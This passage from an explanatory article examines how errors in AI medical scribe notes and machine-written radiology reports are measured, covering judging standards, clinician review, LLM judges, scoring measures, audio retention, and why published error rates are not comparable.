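| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
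| Both models and the tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The figure of one note in three therefore depends on the scribes tested, the strict standard and the particular pair of models used. GPT-5.5 alone would have given a figure closer to one in two. The researchers sell evaluation tools, which gives them an interest in concluding that scribes need checking, but they published their prompts and verdicts so that others can repeat the count.

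### What clinicians catch before signing

Fox and colleagues and the Ontario evaluators judged drafts that no treating doctor had reviewed, so they did not measure how many errors a clinician would have caught. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes a training framework for doctors who use scribes, argues that review is a safeguard only if reviewers are competent and the review actually happens, and that published evidence does not establish either condition.

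Regulators still rely on clinician review. The Ontario auditor cited the UK as stricter because NHS England's 2025 guidance called for AI scribes to be registered as medical devices. But Fox and colleagues report that, under guidance from July 2026, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device in Great Britain, and that this determination depends on the clinician's review.

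Taylor and colleagues come closest to observing the review in practice. In their study, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe in real clinics in July and August 2024. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts they assessed, hallucinations in 11.5%, and misattributed or wrongly included material in 9.3%. In 5.3% of drafts, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

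The vendor's editing data covered 960 notes, of which physicians left 14.9% unchanged. They may not have missed anything, since they had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed. The variation between physicians is more worrying. One changed 1.9% of the words on average and another 69.3%, and the quality of the drafts seems unlikely to have varied that much.

Surveys can't show how many errors clinicians miss, because clinicians can report only the errors they notice. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the UK general practitioners who used ambient AI tools reported finding errors in 10–30% of their documentation. A better test would be to plant known errors in draft notes from simulated consultations, have clinicians review the drafts at their normal speed, and count the errors left in the signed notes.

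Automated review would not remove the need for this test. In the companion paper *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight designs of language-model judge on pairs of notes that were identical except for one flaw. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking the note for each one worked better, but the best version caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

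### Machine-written radiology reports

Researchers usually evaluate a machine-written radiology report by comparing it with a radiologist's report on the same scan. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split both reports into findings, match them and grade the differences.

| Radiologist's report | Machine-written report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Missing, critical |
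| Moderate fluid in the lungs | No fluid in the lungs | Incorrect, urgent |
| Not mentioned | Pneumonia in the right lung | Unsupported, urgent |
| Mildly enlarged heart | Mildly enlarged heart | Correct |

The system also has two lower grades, "notable" for findings that need follow-up and "routine" for the rest. Only errors above "routine" count as significant, so this report has three. The missing negative is critical because it answers the doctor's question. Leaving it out might not matter on a scan ordered for another reason.

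Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, ignore normal findings and give abnormal ones a weight: 1 if urgent, 0.5 if they would change treatment without being urgent, 0.25 if they are only worth recording, and 0 if they are expected or harmless. The weight depends on the patient. Calcium in the main artery counts for nothing at 75 but may count for 0.5 at 25. If every matched finding is accurate, the basic score is:

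score = (weight of correct findings − weight of false findings) ÷ (weight of all findings in the radiologist's report)

Suppose a radiologist reports a collapsed lung under pressure (severity weight 1) and a nodule (0.5). A machine-written report includes the nodule, misses the collapsed lung and invents a moderate collection of fluid around the lung (0.5). It scores (0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 1.5 = 0, the same as a template report that calls everything normal. Unlike in the weighted error count described in the previous section, correct findings can offset false ones in this score.

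Recent automatic measures agree with radiologists fairly well but far from perfectly. Baharoon and colleagues compared their score with six radiologists' counts of significant errors on 50 chest X-ray cases. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means the rankings agree on about 80% of pairs. Their score reached 0.61–0.71 across four sets of reports, while BLEU, an older measure of shared wording, ranged from 0.13 to 0.52. Their severity-weighted error count agreed with the radiologists more closely than their score did, at 0.77–0.80.

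*RadRef (2026)* reports lower agreement. When radiologists ranked one report above another, four recent measures gave the same order in about 73–77% of pairs, with CRIMSON the highest. An organisation could use such a measure to compare two versions of a system over many reports, but the measure would too often rank the worse of two individual reports higher.

Radiologists also disagree with one another, which limits how well any measure can do. In *TransXplainRRG (2026)*, two radiologists graded the risk posed by generated reports, and their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more, was only 0.446. Corbière and colleagues had radiologists read 300 CT reports with up to seven planted errors each. The researchers intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists gave that rating to only 29% of the 1,582 errors they recorded.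 Audit results could therefore differ greatly depending on whether the audit's designers or clinicians decide which errors are serious.

A simple baseline makes these scores easier to interpret. Corbière and colleagues compared 13 CT models with a template that describes a normal scan without looking at the image. Most of the models made a larger number of significant errors than the template, because their unsupported findings outnumbered the real findings they reported correctly. Several chest X-ray models outperformed the template.

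All of these measures treat the radiologist's report as the source record, although the component's input was the image. If the radiologist overlooked a small nodule and the component reported it, they count the nodule as a hallucination. To check whether a finding is really there, an auditor has to go back to the scan.

### Keeping the source record

An auditor cannot check a report against its input if the vendor has deleted the input. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that Nabla, a company whose medical transcription tool used OpenAI's Whisper speech-recognition model, erased the original audio, citing data safety. Researchers had found that Whisper sometimes added sentences that nobody had spoken, and an auditor could not have identified these without the recording. Vendors can change their retention rules, so an auditor should get the current rule in writing before choosing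 a sample.

In one case from Fox and colleagues' study, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Someone reading only the note would see nothing odd about that entry, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

An audit needs more than the transcript, because the transcript is itself the output of a component. If the speech recogniser adds a sentence nobody said and the scribe copies it into the note, a checker who reads only the transcript will pass the claim. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study remembered the visit independently of the transcript, which helps with this problem, but they assessed the drafts a median of 3.9 hours later. The researchers suggest that future studies compare notes with recorded transcripts.

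Privacy is a serious reason to delete the audio. The Ontario auditor describes a hospital where an unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. A reasonable compromise is to keep the audio for a random sample of consultations, with the patients' consent and restricted access, and delete it on a fixed date after the audit. The organisation should store each recording with the original draft and the signed note, because finding out which errors the clinician corrected, missed or introduced requires comparing all three.

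### Why the rates can't be ranked

The published figures look comparable until their units are written out.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor General of Ontario | 45% | Vendors whose scribe invented something in the tests |
| Fox and colleagues | 31.3% | Notes with at least one verified error of any kind, including omissions |
| Taylor and colleagues | 11.5% | Notes in which the physician noticed a hallucination |
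| Corbière and colleagues | 2.6 | Errors a radiologist recorded per report, most reports having planted errors |

None of these figures is an unsupported-claim rate, and converting one into another requires the underlying claims. The 11.5% figure is not evidence that the scribe in California was better than the ones Fox and colleagues tested, because physicians working from memory probably notice fewer errors than models that search every note 12 times.

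Audit results depend on the judging standard as well as the unit, so converting them to the same unit would not make them comparable. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the same notes. In another vendor's study, the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when the researchers counted reasonable medical inferences as supported.

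The mix of errors also depends on the method. Omissions made up 54–86% of errors in earlier scribe audits but only 23.1% in Fox and colleagues' count. Their models confirmed 6.1% of candidate omissions, compared with 24.6% of candidate fabrications, partly because it is harder to prove that a missing fact is important. The models also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a doctor might not look for it.

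Even products in the same study can be hard to rank. One of Fox and colleagues' three scribes received transcripts while the other two received audio, and the ranking of those two reversed under the lenient standard. According to UW Medicine, a Veterans Health Administration study avoided part of this problem by giving 11 scribes and 18 clinicians recordings of the same five visits. But its 30 raters scored the notes on a general quality scale. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note on that kind of scale had a correlation of only 0.07.

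NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but Fox and colleagues found no official standard for calculating one. A buyer who wants to compare products should therefore test them on the same recordings, with the same checker, judging rule and unit. The buyer also needs a large enough sample to tell the products apart. When Fox and colleagues used 115 notes, the interval around the share of notes with an error ran from 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to separate two products whose true rates differ by ten percentage points.
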